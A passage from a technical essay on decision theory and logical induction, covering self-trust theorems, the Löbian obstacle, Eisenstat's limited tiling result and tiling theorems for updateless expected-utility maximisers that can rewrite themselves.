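and the same holds for any other rational threshold between 0 and 1. If Gₙ cost $0.75 on infinitely many days, it would be true on all of them, and T could prove this by running the inductor. A trader that bought one share at a time would gain $0.25 on each. If Gₙ cost $0.85, it would be false, and a trader that sold a share would keep the $0.85. Only prices close to 0.8 are safe from both traders.

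The proof uses traders that switch from inaction to full trading over a price range of 1/n, but it works equally well with any range that an efficient program can write down. With a range of 2⁻ⁿ, it shows that the price of Gₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of 0.8 from some day on.

*Logical Induction* uses the analogy of a friend with a brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become confident that the claim is true or that it is false, your confidence makes you wrong. This pushes your credence towards 80%, until you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will find it on.

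Unlike the reflective distribution, the inductor needs no infinitesimals here. Its price for Gₙ on day n is a rational number, so Gₙ is either true or false, and once D settles Gₙ, the price moves to 1 or 0. No efficient trader can find a systematic bias in the earlier prices. The proportion of true sentences among G₁, …, Gₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0.8.

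### Today's price and tomorrow's

A theorem about later beliefs has to specify how much later. A function f from days to days is a deferral function if

1. f(n) > n for every n, and
2. a program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).

Both n + 1 and 2ⁿ qualify, as do functions that grow much faster. The second condition excludes functions so slow to calculate that day f(n) would arrive before the calculation finished. Below, m stands for f(n).

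For any deferral function and any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

ℙₙ(φₙ) − 𝔼ₙ("ℙₘ(φₙ)") → 0.

This is the theorem of no expected net update, and it matches the consequence of Reflection that present credence should equal expected future credence. The inductor cannot keep assigning φₙ a low probability while expecting to assign it a high one later. The theorem of expected future expectations is the same result for quantities: 𝔼ₙ(Xₙ) approaches 𝔼ₙ("𝔼ₘ(Xₙ)").

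To see what enforces this, suppose that φₙ costs $0.40 on day n, but the inductor expects it to cost $0.60 on day m. A trader buys one share of φₙ for $0.40. It also sells a bundle of shares in sentences such as "ℙₘ(φₙ) > 0.5" that together pay out about the price of φₙ on day m. The bundle sells for $0.60, which leaves the trader with $0.20. On day m, the bundle concerns the inductor's current price, so by the introspection theorem it costs about as much as a share of φₙ. The trader reverses both trades at almost no cost and keeps the $0.20.

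The trader must recognise day m when it comes, which the second condition on f makes possible. It must also limit its open trades, because until day m there may be plausible worlds in which φₙ is false, the bundle pays $1 and the trader is down $0.80.

The proof in *Logical Induction* replaces this trader with a general theorem called preemptive learning. Suppose that, for every large n, the price of φₙ is at least 0.9 on day n or some later day. Then, for large n, the price is already close to 0.9 or higher on day n. A similar theorem holds for the difference between two expectations. By introspection, the expected values of φₙ and "ℙₘ(φₙ)" nearly agree on day m, so they also nearly agree on day n.

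### The self-trust theorem

No expected net update concerns averages. An inductor could satisfy it and still think that its later prices will be too high whenever they are high and too low whenever they are low. A stronger theorem excludes this. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m and that an efficient program can calculate from them. Then

𝔼ₙ("Xₙ × w") − 𝔼ₙ("𝔼ₘ(Xₙ) × w") → 0.

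The weight selects some of the possible outcomes for the later prices, and by the theorem, the inductor expects no net error in those cases either.

The self-trust theorem uses a weight that tests whether the later price exceeds a threshold p. A sharp test would jump from 0 to 1 at p, but the weight has to be continuous. *Logical Induction* therefore defines a softened indicator for any width δ > 0:

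- Ind(x > p) = 0 if x ≤ p,
- Ind(x > p) = (x − p)/δ if p < x ≤ p + δ,
- Ind(x > p) = 1 if x > p + δ.

Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let w be Ind(ℙₘ(φₙ) > p). The theorem is then

𝔼ₙ("1(φₙ) × w") ≳ p × 𝔼ₙ("w"),

where "≳" means that the left side can fall below the right only by an amount that tends to 0. The threshold and the width may change from day to day. The proof is short. By the theorem with general weights, the left side is close to 𝔼ₙ("ℙₘ(φₙ) × w"). Whenever w is above 0, ℙₘ(φₙ) is above p, so this expectation is at least p × 𝔼ₙ("w"), apart from a vanishing error.

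Informally, dividing both sides by 𝔼ₙ("w") shows that the present probability of φₙ, given that its later price will exceed p, is at least p. Suppose φₙ costs $0.30 today, and the inductor gives probability 0.25 to the price rising to 0.96 by day m and otherwise expects it to stay below 0.95. Take p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01. The weight is 1 if the price rises and 0 if it does not, so the cases in which it rises must contribute at least 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375 to today's price of 0.30. The inductor therefore assigns φₙ a low probability today, but a high probability conditional on later coming to believe it.

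### Why the threshold has to be soft

Let Jₙ be a sentence equivalent to "ℙₘ(Jₙ) < 0.7", where day m is later than day n. The traders that fix the price of Gₙ also keep the price of Jₙ close to 0.7 on day m. Its price on day n is then also close to 0.7, by no expected net update.

The statement that the later price of Jₙ is at least 0.7 is the negation of Jₙ, so its price today is about $0.30. The sentence "Jₙ, and ℙₘ(Jₙ) ≥ 0.7" is a contradiction that T can refute for every n, so its price tends to 0. The probability of Jₙ given that its later price is at least 0.7 is therefore about 0/0.3 = 0, but trust with a sharp threshold would require it to be at least 0.7.

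A softened test avoids this, as it does for the reflective distribution. If the weight w rises from 0 at a price of 0.69 to 1 at a price of 0.71, the later price will be so close to 0.7 that w is about 0.5 whether Jₙ is true or false. The expected value of 1(Jₙ) × w is then about 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which satisfies the theorem's requirement of at least 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.345.

If the weight starts to rise at exactly 0.7, both sides of the inequality tend to 0. The weight is then positive only when Jₙ is false, so 1(Jₙ) × w is always 0. The theorem still holds because the later price exceeds 0.7, if at all, by a fraction of δ that tends to 0, so the expected weight also tends to 0.

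The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to outperform it on a liar sentence. The probability of Jₙ is close to 0 given a later price of exactly 0.7, but about 0.7 given a later price extremely close to 0.7.

### Reflection and weaker kinds of deference

A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version of van Fraassen's Reflection principle. For any credence r, choose a weight that is positive only when the later price is within 0.01 of r. By the theorem with general weights, the present probability of φₙ given this weight is within about 0.01 of r. Van Fraassen proposed Reflection as a requirement of rationality, but this version follows from the absence of exploitable prices. It leaves out exact conditions because of sentences like Jₙ.

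Philosophers have also weakened Reflection for other reasons. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) consider deference to modest experts, who are less than certain that they deserve it. Exact Reflection fails for such experts. Suppose an expert's credence function is ρ, and ρ assigns only 0.9 to the claim that the expert's credence function is ρ. Someone who learns that this claim is true is certain of it, but Reflection requires her to have credence 0.9 in it. The most popular replacement, New Reflection, avoids the contradiction but allows her to defer to someone she regards as an anti-expert.

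*Deference Done Better* proposes a middle way, which counts someone as deferring to an expert if she would prefer to make every decision using the expert's opinions instead of her own. Under the corresponding principle, Total Trust, her expectation of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, should be at least t, for every quantity X and every number t. Total Trust has the same form as the self-trust theorem, but with a sharp threshold.

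An agent can have Total Trust in an expert without adopting the expert's credences. *Local Trust* describes Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% confident but whom one should still allow to decide. Suppose Alice's credence in a claim will be 0.75 or 0.95, with equal probability. You think the claim is true 70% of the time when her credence is 0.75, and 98% of the time when it is 0.95, so your own credence is 0.84. If a bet costs $0.80 and pays $1 if the claim is true, you would buy it and expect to gain $0.04. If you let Alice decide, your expected gain would be $0.09, because she would buy the bet only if her credence were 0.95.

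A logical inductor comes closer to Reflection than this, since it expects its later prices to be accurate at every level and not just good enough to act on. Introspection helps by making the later inductor almost certain of its own prices, and so only slightly modest. But the present inductor does not have Total Trust in its later self. Suppose someone will offer a bet on Jₙ on day m for exactly $0.70, and the later inductor will buy it if its price for Jₙ is at least 0.7. The present inductor can foresee that its later self will buy only when Jₙ is false. At $0.69 the problem disappears for large n, because the later inductor buys whether Jₙ is true or false.

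Dorst and colleagues show that Total Trust is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own. *Logical Induction* sets a similar goal for a reasoner working on a hard problem, which should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. For error measured by squared distance from the truth, the inductor meets this goal up to a vanishing margin. If φₙ costs q today, the expected error of today's price is q(1 − q). Using the later price itself as the weight w, we find that the expected error of the later price is about q − 𝔼ₙ("ℙₘ(φₙ)²"). The expected improvement is then

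𝔼ₙ("ℙₘ(φₙ)²") − q²,

which is the variance of the later price. If today's price is 0.6 and the later price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, the expected error falls from 0.24 to 0.15.

### How far the trust extends

Like the inductor's other guarantees, these apply only in the long run, to sequences of sentences that an efficient program can list, so they guarantee nothing about a single sentence on a single day. The self-trust theorem is also limited in rare cases. Its error is an absolute amount that tends to 0, so if the expected weight also tends to 0, the theorem does not constrain the ratio between the two sides. For example, if an inductor gives a probability of one in a million, falling toward 0, to a later price being above 0.95, the theorem does not determine how far it should trust that price.

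The trust also extends only to later stages of the same inductor. The expression ℙₘ(φₙ) refers to the output of a particular program on day m. This removes van Fraassen's problem of Ulysses and the Sirens, because interfering with a physical machine does not change what the program would output. But a parent also needs to know that the machine it builds will run that program correctly. The theorems do not cover this, or the case of a successor that uses a different inductor.

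### Does the theorem answer the Löbian obstacle?

*Logical Induction* traces the search for self-trust back to David Hilbert. It notes that Gödel ruled out strong forms of self-trust for formal proof, although human mathematicians trust their future reasoning most of the time. MIRI reads the self-trust theorem as achieving one aim of its earlier research on reflection, which was to write down a computable reasoning system that asserts a reflection principle about itself. A proof-based agent cannot accept "if my later self proves A, then A is true", but a logical inductor accepts something like "if my later self is confident of A, then A is probably true". The inductor avoids the inconsistency of the probabilistic soundness schema because its trust is conditional and approximate, with a soft confidence threshold.

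*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions whether the obstacle was ever a problem. It describes the obstacle as the result that an agent can trust only reasoners with strictly weaker systems, where trusting a reasoner means formally proving that its conclusions will be true. The post argues that this definition of trust is wrong, because under it no agent can trust even itself. Every agent that acts on its logic already assumes, without proof, that the logic fits the world. That assumption covers any valid proof in the logic, whoever found it, so an agent can have a more powerful subordinate search for proofs and then use the results.

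A critic in the discussion under the post replied that if the agent adds the assumption to its logic, it gets a stronger logic that lets it trust the old logic but not the new one, so it still cannot trust an equal that makes the same assumption. If the assumption stays outside the logic, the critic added, the agent's design is unchanged and it still cannot delegate. The post's author answered that the subordinate's other beliefs do not matter as long as it produces valid proofs in the original logic, and that the obstacle concerns only the subordinate's reasoning, while whether it will act on that reasoning is a separate problem. The critic objected that the difficulty was trusting proofs before seeing them, as an agent must when it delegates an important task, since it can check finished proofs. The critic later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that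 made the obstacle unavoidable.

The critic is right that the self-trust theorem covers unseen reasoning. In the proof-based setting, the parent could not check its successor's proof because the successor had not found it yet. Likewise, on day n the inductor has not yet done the reasoning that will move its price by day m, so its trust goes beyond accepting proofs it has checked.

The post's author also objected that a price for an arithmetical sentence reflects what follows from the axioms, so treating it as a belief about the actual numbers requires also assuming that the axioms are sound. The critic replied that logical induction does not presuppose any particular model of arithmetic. On this view, the inductor is uncertain which model is right, and people may be too.

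This reply explains how to interpret the prices but does not make them accurate. Consider Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new axiom is false, but the extended theory is still consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An inductor over this theory becomes certain of the false axiom and trusts its later prices just as much as an inductor over true axioms would. The proof-based parent had to establish that its successor's conclusions would be true. The self-trust theorem shows only that, judged by the inductor's present prices, its later prices have no systematic error.

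MIRI's reading is also limited because the theorems in this section concern reasoning, not action. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm does not make decisions. A successor that ran the same inductor and always chose the action with the lowest expected utility would still satisfy every one of these theorems.

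## From trusting beliefs to trusting actions: a limited theorem for logical inductors

Trust in actions needs a separate theorem from trust in beliefs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that Armstrong's work on Löb's theorem and probability gave no positive tiling result, and they sketch such results for expected-utility maximisers. An earlier, narrower result, from 2018, by MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat concerns an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose its actions. In the long run, such an agent sees no advantage in letting any simple rule make a fixed number of its upcoming choices.

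### An agent that chooses by expected utility

On each day t, the agent takes action 0 or action 1. A computable function U assigns every infinite sequence of actions a utility between 0 and 1. U must also be continuous, the condition Fallenstein proposed as a remedy for procrastination.

The agent's inductor estimates these utilities, which requires its traders to have a record of the agent's past actions. A logical inductor has no way to focus on the sentences that matter. After 50 days there are about 10¹⁵ possible histories, and there may be no efficient way to work out which one is real. Without the record, traders could not find the sentences about the agent's own situation, and the prices of those sentences might never become accurate.

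Continuity creates a difficulty. Late choices hardly change U, so the expected utilities of any two rules for making them converge. A theorem about U itself would hold trivially, even for the worst possible rule. Eisenstat's theorem therefore uses a rescaled utility. Let δ be an easily computed bound on how much the choices from day t onwards can still change U. If an option has utility u, and the agent's own choices would have utility u₀, the rescaled utility of the option is

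V = (u − u₀ + δ) / 2δ.

This always lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1/2 for the agent's own choices. Suppose δ is 0.001 and another option is better than the agent's own choices by 0.0004. Then V = 0.0014/0.002 = 0.7, so a difference of 0.0004 in U becomes a difference of 0.2 in V.

On day t, the agent compares its expected values of V for "action 0 today, then my own choices" and "action 1 today, then my own choices". It takes action 0 if the first is at least as high as the second, and action 1 otherwise.

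### The theorem and its main assumption

The inductor can refer to today's action in two ways, as a particular action ("action 1") or as the output of the agent's program ("whatever I do today"). If the agent is going to take action 1, both descriptions refer to the same action, but the inductor's probabilities may not reflect this yet, so it may assign them different expected utilities.

The main assumption is that this difference disappears as t grows. For a fixed number c, this must hold even if up to c of the most recent actions in the agent's actual history are replaced with any others. In each resulting history, the expected utility of "whatever I do today" must approach that of the particular action the agent would take. There are at most 2ᶜ cases, or 1,024 if c is 10, and an efficient program must be able to bound how fast each difference shrinks.

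Given this assumption, let B be any efficiently computable rule that assigns an action to each day. The theorem states that

𝔼ₜ(V if the agent keeps choosing) ≳ 𝔼ₜ(V if B makes the next c choices),

where "≳" again allows a shortfall that tends to 0. After B's turn, the agent takes over again. The expected gain from using B, measured on the rescaled utility, therefore becomes negative or shrinks to nothing.

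### Trusting one more step at a time

The proof starts with today's choice alone:

1. The expected utility of "whatever I do today" is close to that of the particular action the agent takes. This is the main assumption, applied to the real past.
2. By the choice rule, that action has at least as high an expected utility as the particular action B would take.
3. A program can work out B's action in time, so the inductor values "whatever B does today" at nearly the same amount as that action.

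So the agent sees no gain in letting B choose today. The proof then compares a short plan, in which B chooses only today, with a long plan, in which B chooses today and tomorrow, to determine whether the agent would gain by letting B choose tomorrow as well.

1. By the theorem on expected future expectations, today's estimate for the short plan is close to what the agent expects tomorrow's inductor to estimate.
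2. The agent works out B's action for today and writes it into the plan explicitly.
3. Tomorrow's inductor can replace "whatever I do today" with the particular action the agent would take. This is the main assumption again, but now for an altered past, in which B made the previous choice.
4. By the choice rule, that action looks at least as good tomorrow as B's action would.
5. The theorem on expected future expectations converts this comparison back into one between today's estimates.

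The short plan is therefore at least as good as the long one, up to a vanishing error. The agent's own choices are at least as good as the short plan, so they are also at least as good as the long one. Repeating this argument extends the comparison one day at a time, until the altered past is longer than the assumption covers.

The third step requires today's inductor to expect that two of tomorrow's estimates will be close. This requires a bound on their difference, which is why the assumption includes a rate of convergence. The proof needs a similar bound whenever it rewrites a plan inside tomorrow's expectation, but the published argument that traders would enforce that bound is informal.

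The agent knows that its later self will follow the choice rule, and it trusts the estimates to which that rule will apply. It never predicts what its later self will do. The argument relies on the inductor's confidence in its later expectations where the proof-based parent needed the soundness schema, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

### Only rules simple enough to simulate

The proof can leave the agent's later choices open, but it requires B's actions to be written out one by one, so B must be a rule that the agent can run in advance. This excludes any B that depends on the inductor's later prices, which the agent does not know yet. It also excludes most rules that respond to their surroundings, because predicting them means simulating the surroundings as well. The remaining rules are more like schedules of actions than like other agents.

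Eisenstat's theorem respects the Vingean principle for the agent's own later self, but it has no implications for a proposed replacement of similar or greater ability. An agent could satisfy the theorem and still wrongly accept or refuse a rewrite that does more than follow a fixed schedule of actions.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski calls the theorem a "limited tiling result" and hopes to improve on it significantly. He has lost interest in proof-based tiling. He thinks probabilistic results can probably be strong enough, and that they need devices that look less suspicious. The theorem supports the claim about devices, since it uses neither a weaker theory for the successor nor an infinite sequence of theories. But it is little evidence that probabilistic results can be strong enough, because the rivals it covers are so weak.

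### When the agent's own choice counts against it

On the agent's actual past, the main assumption is usually reasonable. If "whatever I do today" were priced below the action the agent then took, a trader could buy the first, sell the second, and profit once the agent acted. But the assumption fails in some environments. Suppose the environment runs a copy of the agent's program and gives utility 0 to the action the program outputs and utility 1 to the other. "Whatever I do" is then certain to yield 0. The inductor can't predict which action the agent will take and assigns each the same probability, so it gives "action 0" and "action 1" an expected utility of 1/2 each.

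The theorem's conclusion would be wrong here because the environment keeps simulating the original program even if the agent rewrites itself. A rule that always takes action 1 therefore does better than the agent, so self-modification is the right choice. The assumption has to exclude such environments.

The assumption is harder to justify for altered pasts. A logical inductor that never explores becomes accurate about what happens when it behaves as usual, but it may remain badly wrong about actions it never takes, because it gets no evidence to correct it. The two Bayesian players of matching pennies had the same problem. This is a serious gap for a self-modifying agent. If it has never rewritten its own code, it has no experience of the consequences, and if it wrongly expected rewriting to go badly, it would never get any.

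In Eisenstat's setting, part of the difficulty goes away because U is an explicit function of actions, so the agent can use U to calculate what would have happened if it had acted differently. The agent still has to be right about how it would behave after a past that never occurred, and the theorem assumes that it is.

### Utility as a function of actions

An agent that can recalculate the past follows causal decision theory when utility is a function of the action sequence, because it judges each action by changing that action and keeping the rest of the environment fixed. This works well in some cases that cause trouble for agents reasoning about their own choices. Offered $5 or $10, the agent takes the $10, because it can calculate both results. It also refuses to pay $1,000 in a blackmail case where paying would only be evidence that it had avoided a larger loss, because recalculating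 shows that it would have been $1,000 richer without paying.

It fails in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1,000. An agent that learns by recalculating always finds that, with the prediction fixed, taking both boxes would have brought $1,000 more. It therefore learns to take both, and finds the closed box empty. The function U cannot represent that a different choice would have been accompanied by a different prediction.

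The agent could estimate utility conditional on its taking certain actions, but these estimates would be unreliable for long sequences of unusual actions, which have very low probabilities. This approach would be evidential decision theory, with utility as an unknown quantity instead of a function. If the agent departs from its usual choice on 1% of days, five departures in a row have probability 10⁻¹⁰. A conditional expectation divides by this probability, so if the correct value is 0.5, an error of only 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the numerator changes it to 0.7. Traders would have very few chances to correct such errors, and B might well require a sequence of this kind.

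A third possibility is to make utility a function of the agent's whole policy, which allows predictions to vary with that policy. Eisenstat's theorem does not cover this case, so it excludes the decision problems in which the benefits of trusting one's later self are most disputed.

### A later self that has forgotten

Instead of keeping a full record of its actions, the agent could remember only the most recent ones and describe its distant past as "whatever I did", but the theorem would then cover only about as many choices as the agent remembers. Suppose it remembers five actions and considers letting B make the next ten choices. By the tenth day, its later self will have forgotten the first few of B's actions and will assume that the agent chose them in its usual way. Its estimate will therefore be for a plan in which B took over later than B actually did, and the agent cannot use that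 estimate to judge the plan it is considering now.

Deferring to a later self normally makes sense because the later self knows more, but here the earlier self has information that the later one will predictably lack.

### How doubt accumulates

Each extra day in the induction adds an error. The errors tend to 0 as t grows, but on any given day they are positive, and they add up. Suppose each is 0.01 on the rescaled utility:

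| Choices handed to B | Total error | What the agent may still expect from B, against 0.5 for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | up to 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.10 | up to 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.50 | up to 1, the maximum |
| 100 | 1.00 | up to 1, the maximum |

After 100 choices the total error is as large as the whole range of V, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent will want to keep choosing for itself. It already guarantees nothing after 50 choices, because the agent's own choices start from the middle of the range.

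For a fixed number of choices, the agent can wait until the error per step is small enough. Once it has fallen to 0.0001, the errors over 100 choices add up to only 0.01. But waiting does not help if the plan grows as fast as the error shrinks. If the error per step on day t is 1/t and the agent wants to trust itself for the next t days, the total error is 1 no matter how long it waits.

The main assumption has the same weakness. A longer plan needs more of the inductor's estimates to agree, and nothing ensures that they all come to agree equally fast. Suppose the agent needs one more agreement each day, and the nth agreement doesn't approximately hold until day 2ⁿ. On day 1,000 the agent needs 1,000 agreements, but only the first nine approximately hold. Restricting the theorem to a constant number of choices avoids this problem.

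For example, a swimmer may be deciding whether to set out for a distant island that keeps receding. She may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach it. But if the swim has 100 stretches, and she thinks she has a 99% chance of carrying on at each one, her chance of arriving is only about 37%. She may sensibly stay on land, even though "just keep swimming" is a better policy and a very simple one. Unlike the agents in the procrastination paradox, who failed because they trusted their successors too much, she fails because many small, reasonable doubts about herself leave her unable to rely on a long plan.

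### Looking only one step ahead

Later in 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to avoid several of these problems by changing what the agent chooses. Each day, the agent's program outputs an action and the program that will run the next day. An expected-utility maximiser picks, from a set of such pairs, the one with the highest expected utility given that it takes that pair's action. The aim is to show that it will always install another maximiser.

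The proof needs four assumptions:

- **Abstract and concrete utilities agree.** As in Eisenstat's theorem, "whatever I do" must have the same expected utility as the action the agent takes. Here the agreement must be exact.
- **The environment is fair.** Learning that the maximiser itself takes a certain action must not be bad news, compared with another program's taking the same action and installing the same successor.
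- **The agent can copy its rivals.** By the time the maximiser has to choose, it must have computed what each rival program would do, and must be able to do the same.
- **The agent trusts its later estimates under a supposition.** If today's agent supposes that tomorrow's action will be x, its estimate under that supposition must match what it expects tomorrow's agent to estimate under it.

Suppose that today some rival program R looks strictly better as a successor than a maximiser does. Tomorrow, R would take some action x and install some further program S. A maximiser running tomorrow could also take x and install S. It picks the best pair by its own estimates, so its choice looks at least as good to it as x and S. By fairness, x and S are worth as much coming from the maximiser as from R. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's estimates, so it should think that the maximiser is at least as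 good as R, which contradicts the supposition. If ties go to the maximiser, an agent that starts as a maximiser will install a maximiser as its successor, and so will every successor after it.

The copying assumption is the most useful addition. In the post's example, the environment rewards a particular dance. The agent isn't sure of the steps, but another program can perform them. "Let that program make its move" then has a higher expected utility than "move the left arm", so the agent has a reason to turn itself into the other program, even though the environment is fair. If the agent can compute the program's next move, it can make that move itself and keep its own way of choosing. Only tomorrow's agent has to compute the move, so today's agent no longer has to write out the program's whole sequence of actions in advance. But tomorrow's agent must still be able to run the program, which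 excludes programs too powerful for it to simulate.

Conditioning on actions also changes what happens in the environment that punishes whatever the agent does. A maximiser that conditions on its actions expects utility 0 from action 0, from action 1 and from "whatever I do", so its estimates agree. The environment is still unfair to it, and the theorem does not apply. One commenter argued that treating utility as a function of actions already implied fairness. The author replied, and the commenter accepted, that an environment could contain a fixed predictor of the maximiser. The environment's response to each action would be fully determined, but learning that the maximiser had chosen an action would still be evidence of a worse result.

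The dispute about the fourth assumption ended less clearly. The same commenter pointed out that logical inductors do not become certain of every true sentence, even in the limit. The author answered that the proof needs the assumption only for claims about the next action, which the inductor will have settled by the time it matters. The author later expressed less confidence in the general principle, however.

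Exploration creates a conflict that the proof does not resolve. An agent that sometimes acts at random does not always pick the best pair, so the step that compares the maximiser with R fails. Without random actions, the agent conditions on events of almost no probability, and its estimates can become arbitrary or even self-confirming. The known guarantees for logical inductors require the chance of an action to shrink slowly enough that its sum over all days is infinite. A chance of 1/n on day n is enough, but 1/n² is not, because its sum is below 1.65.

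The proof also depends on exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit. The author hoped that looking one step ahead would keep errors from accumulating. That seems right for the comparison on a single day, but an error of 0.01 still lets a rival look better by up to 0.01 when it is no better. A strict maximiser would then install the rival, and nothing ensures that the rival would install a maximiser in turn, so one such mistake can break a long chain of maximisers.

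The author did not know how this agent would handle a button that it should press as late as possible but must press eventually, or what it would do as Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue him only if the driver predicts that he will pay once he is safe in town, when he has nothing left to gain from paying.

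## Tiling theorems for expected-utility maximisers

Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly bind himself in the desert to pay, but once in town he would rather keep the money. An agent like this does not tile, because its earlier self has a reason to rewrite its later self. Demski and colleagues avoid this conflict by studying agents that make every choice using their prior, the beliefs they held before observing anything. Their results, which they call mathematical sketches, are about two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory Wei Dai introduced in 2009.

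Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging puzzle illustrates choosing from the prior. A reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being disposed to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that updates on the coin therefore refuses to pay, even though it would have wanted to commit itself to paying before the flip. A UDT agent pays without having to commit itself beforehand.

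This removes a problem Eisenstat had to solve in his proof. His agent needed confidence in its later estimates because its later self would act on them. In UDT, the agent learns from an observation which choice it faces but does not change the probabilities it uses to make that choice, so it has no later estimates to trust. It depends heavily on its prior. In *coherent care* (2026), Demski considers this a real drawback of UDT, since someone has to supply the prior before UDT yields any recommendation.

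### Actions that rewrite the agent

A policy assigns an action to each observation o the agent might make, where an observation includes everything the agent remembers. A policy-point is a single entry (o, a) in the policy, meaning "on observing o, do a". Some actions are self-modifying and force certain policy-points on the agent. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot that can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to alter them.

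Suppose that on Monday the robot rewires itself to take the train on Tuesday instead of the bus. Its *effective policy* is to pretend to solder on Monday and take the train on Tuesday. In general, we find the effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart, writing in the responses that the modification would have forced, and repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in a single result, which excludes endless loops of modification and cases where the result depends on the order of the replacements.

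An agent at one moment *trusts* itself at another if, given a stated set of possible modifications, it does not prefer to modify that other self. The theorems depend on which modifications are in the set. In this set-up, every modification is certain to work, and none can depend on the existing policy. Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes a successor paper, "Communication & Trust", which has no special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

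### Choosing the whole policy at once

Let E(u | X) be the agent's expected utility under its prior, given X. UDT 1.1 considers every policy and adopts the π with the highest

E(u | my policy is π).

No agent tiles in every environment, since an environment could simply punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified. The theorems therefore need a fairness assumption. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python. The definition of a decision problem in *coherent care* includes a similar restriction: the problem can depend on what a decision procedure would choose in any situation, even a hypothetical one, but not on the procedure's source code. For UDT 1.1, the assumption is called Policy Fairness:

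If two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility.

Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove this, take any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy contains no self-modification and is therefore its own effective policy. Since both policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness, so the agent can do equally well by adopting the resulting behaviour from the start.

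The proof shows that every self-modifying policy ties with one that is not self-modifying. The agent therefore has no reason for or against rewriting itself, so whether it does depends on how it breaks ties. The choice makes no difference to its outward behaviour, but it could matter to a designer who wants to preserve a safeguard inside the agent.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. One calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust itself at other times. Recalculating the policy at each decision would not help, because the agent would still not be reasoning about its other selves. A powerful agent could not work this way in practice, because new situations require new thinking. The theorem therefore does not provide the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires.

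### One choice at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, comes closer to this. On observing o, it takes the action a with the highest

E(u | I do a on observing o).

It still uses the prior, but it chooses only one response at a time and treats its other responses as facts it may be uncertain about. As a result, it can coordinate badly with itself.

Dai found several problems of this kind in 2010. In one, an agent chooses between a red and a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to choose again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mismatch pays nothing. The agent knows these rules on both tries.

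Let q be the probability the agent assigns to choosing green on the other try, and suppose for simplicity that its current choice does not affect q. Green is then worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so the agent prefers red if q is below 1/3. Now suppose that on the first try it can also press green and rewire itself to press green on the second.

| Chance of green on the other try | Green | Red | Green, with rewiring |
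|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| 1/3 | $3.33 | $3.33 | $10.00 |
| 0.6 | $6.00 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $10.00 |

An agent with q = 0.2 that cannot rewire itself chooses red on both tries and ends up with $5. Rewiring raises its expected payoff from $4 to $10. An agent with q = 0.6 would choose green on both tries without rewiring, but because it isn't sure that it will, it still expects to gain $4 by rewiring itself. An agent gains nothing from rewiring only if it is certain that its choice on the other try will be green.

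The problem arises because the agent knows which try it is on, so the two choices are separate policy-points. If both tries looked the same, a single policy-point would cover them, and UDT 1.0 would choose green every time.

Theorem 2 excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then at every observation that policy's action, judged alone, is at least as good as the agent's actual action. The agent with q = 0.2 violates this when it cannot rewire itself, because two greens are better than two reds as a policy, but judged alone, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4.

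Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. Its actual policy would then include that action. Policy Fairness implies that the corresponding effective policy is equally good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at that observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action is not self-modifying, which contradicts the agent's strict preference.

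Demski and colleagues openly acknowledge that this argument is weak, because the agent's self-trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The proof does not depend on how the agent reaches those decisions.

### Five assumptions for one act of trust

Theorem 3 replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent observes o and considers a self-modifying action m that would force it to do f at another observation, o′. V(a) is the agent's expected utility if it does a at o, and V(a, b) is its expected utility if it also does b at o′.

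*Limited Self-Modification* restricts m so that a self-modifying action changes exactly one policy-point, at a different observation, and cannot force a response that is itself self-modifying.

*Fine-Grained Fairness* applies the idea of fairness to single actions. Let m̂ be the outwardly identical counterpart of m. Then

V(m) = V(m̂, f).

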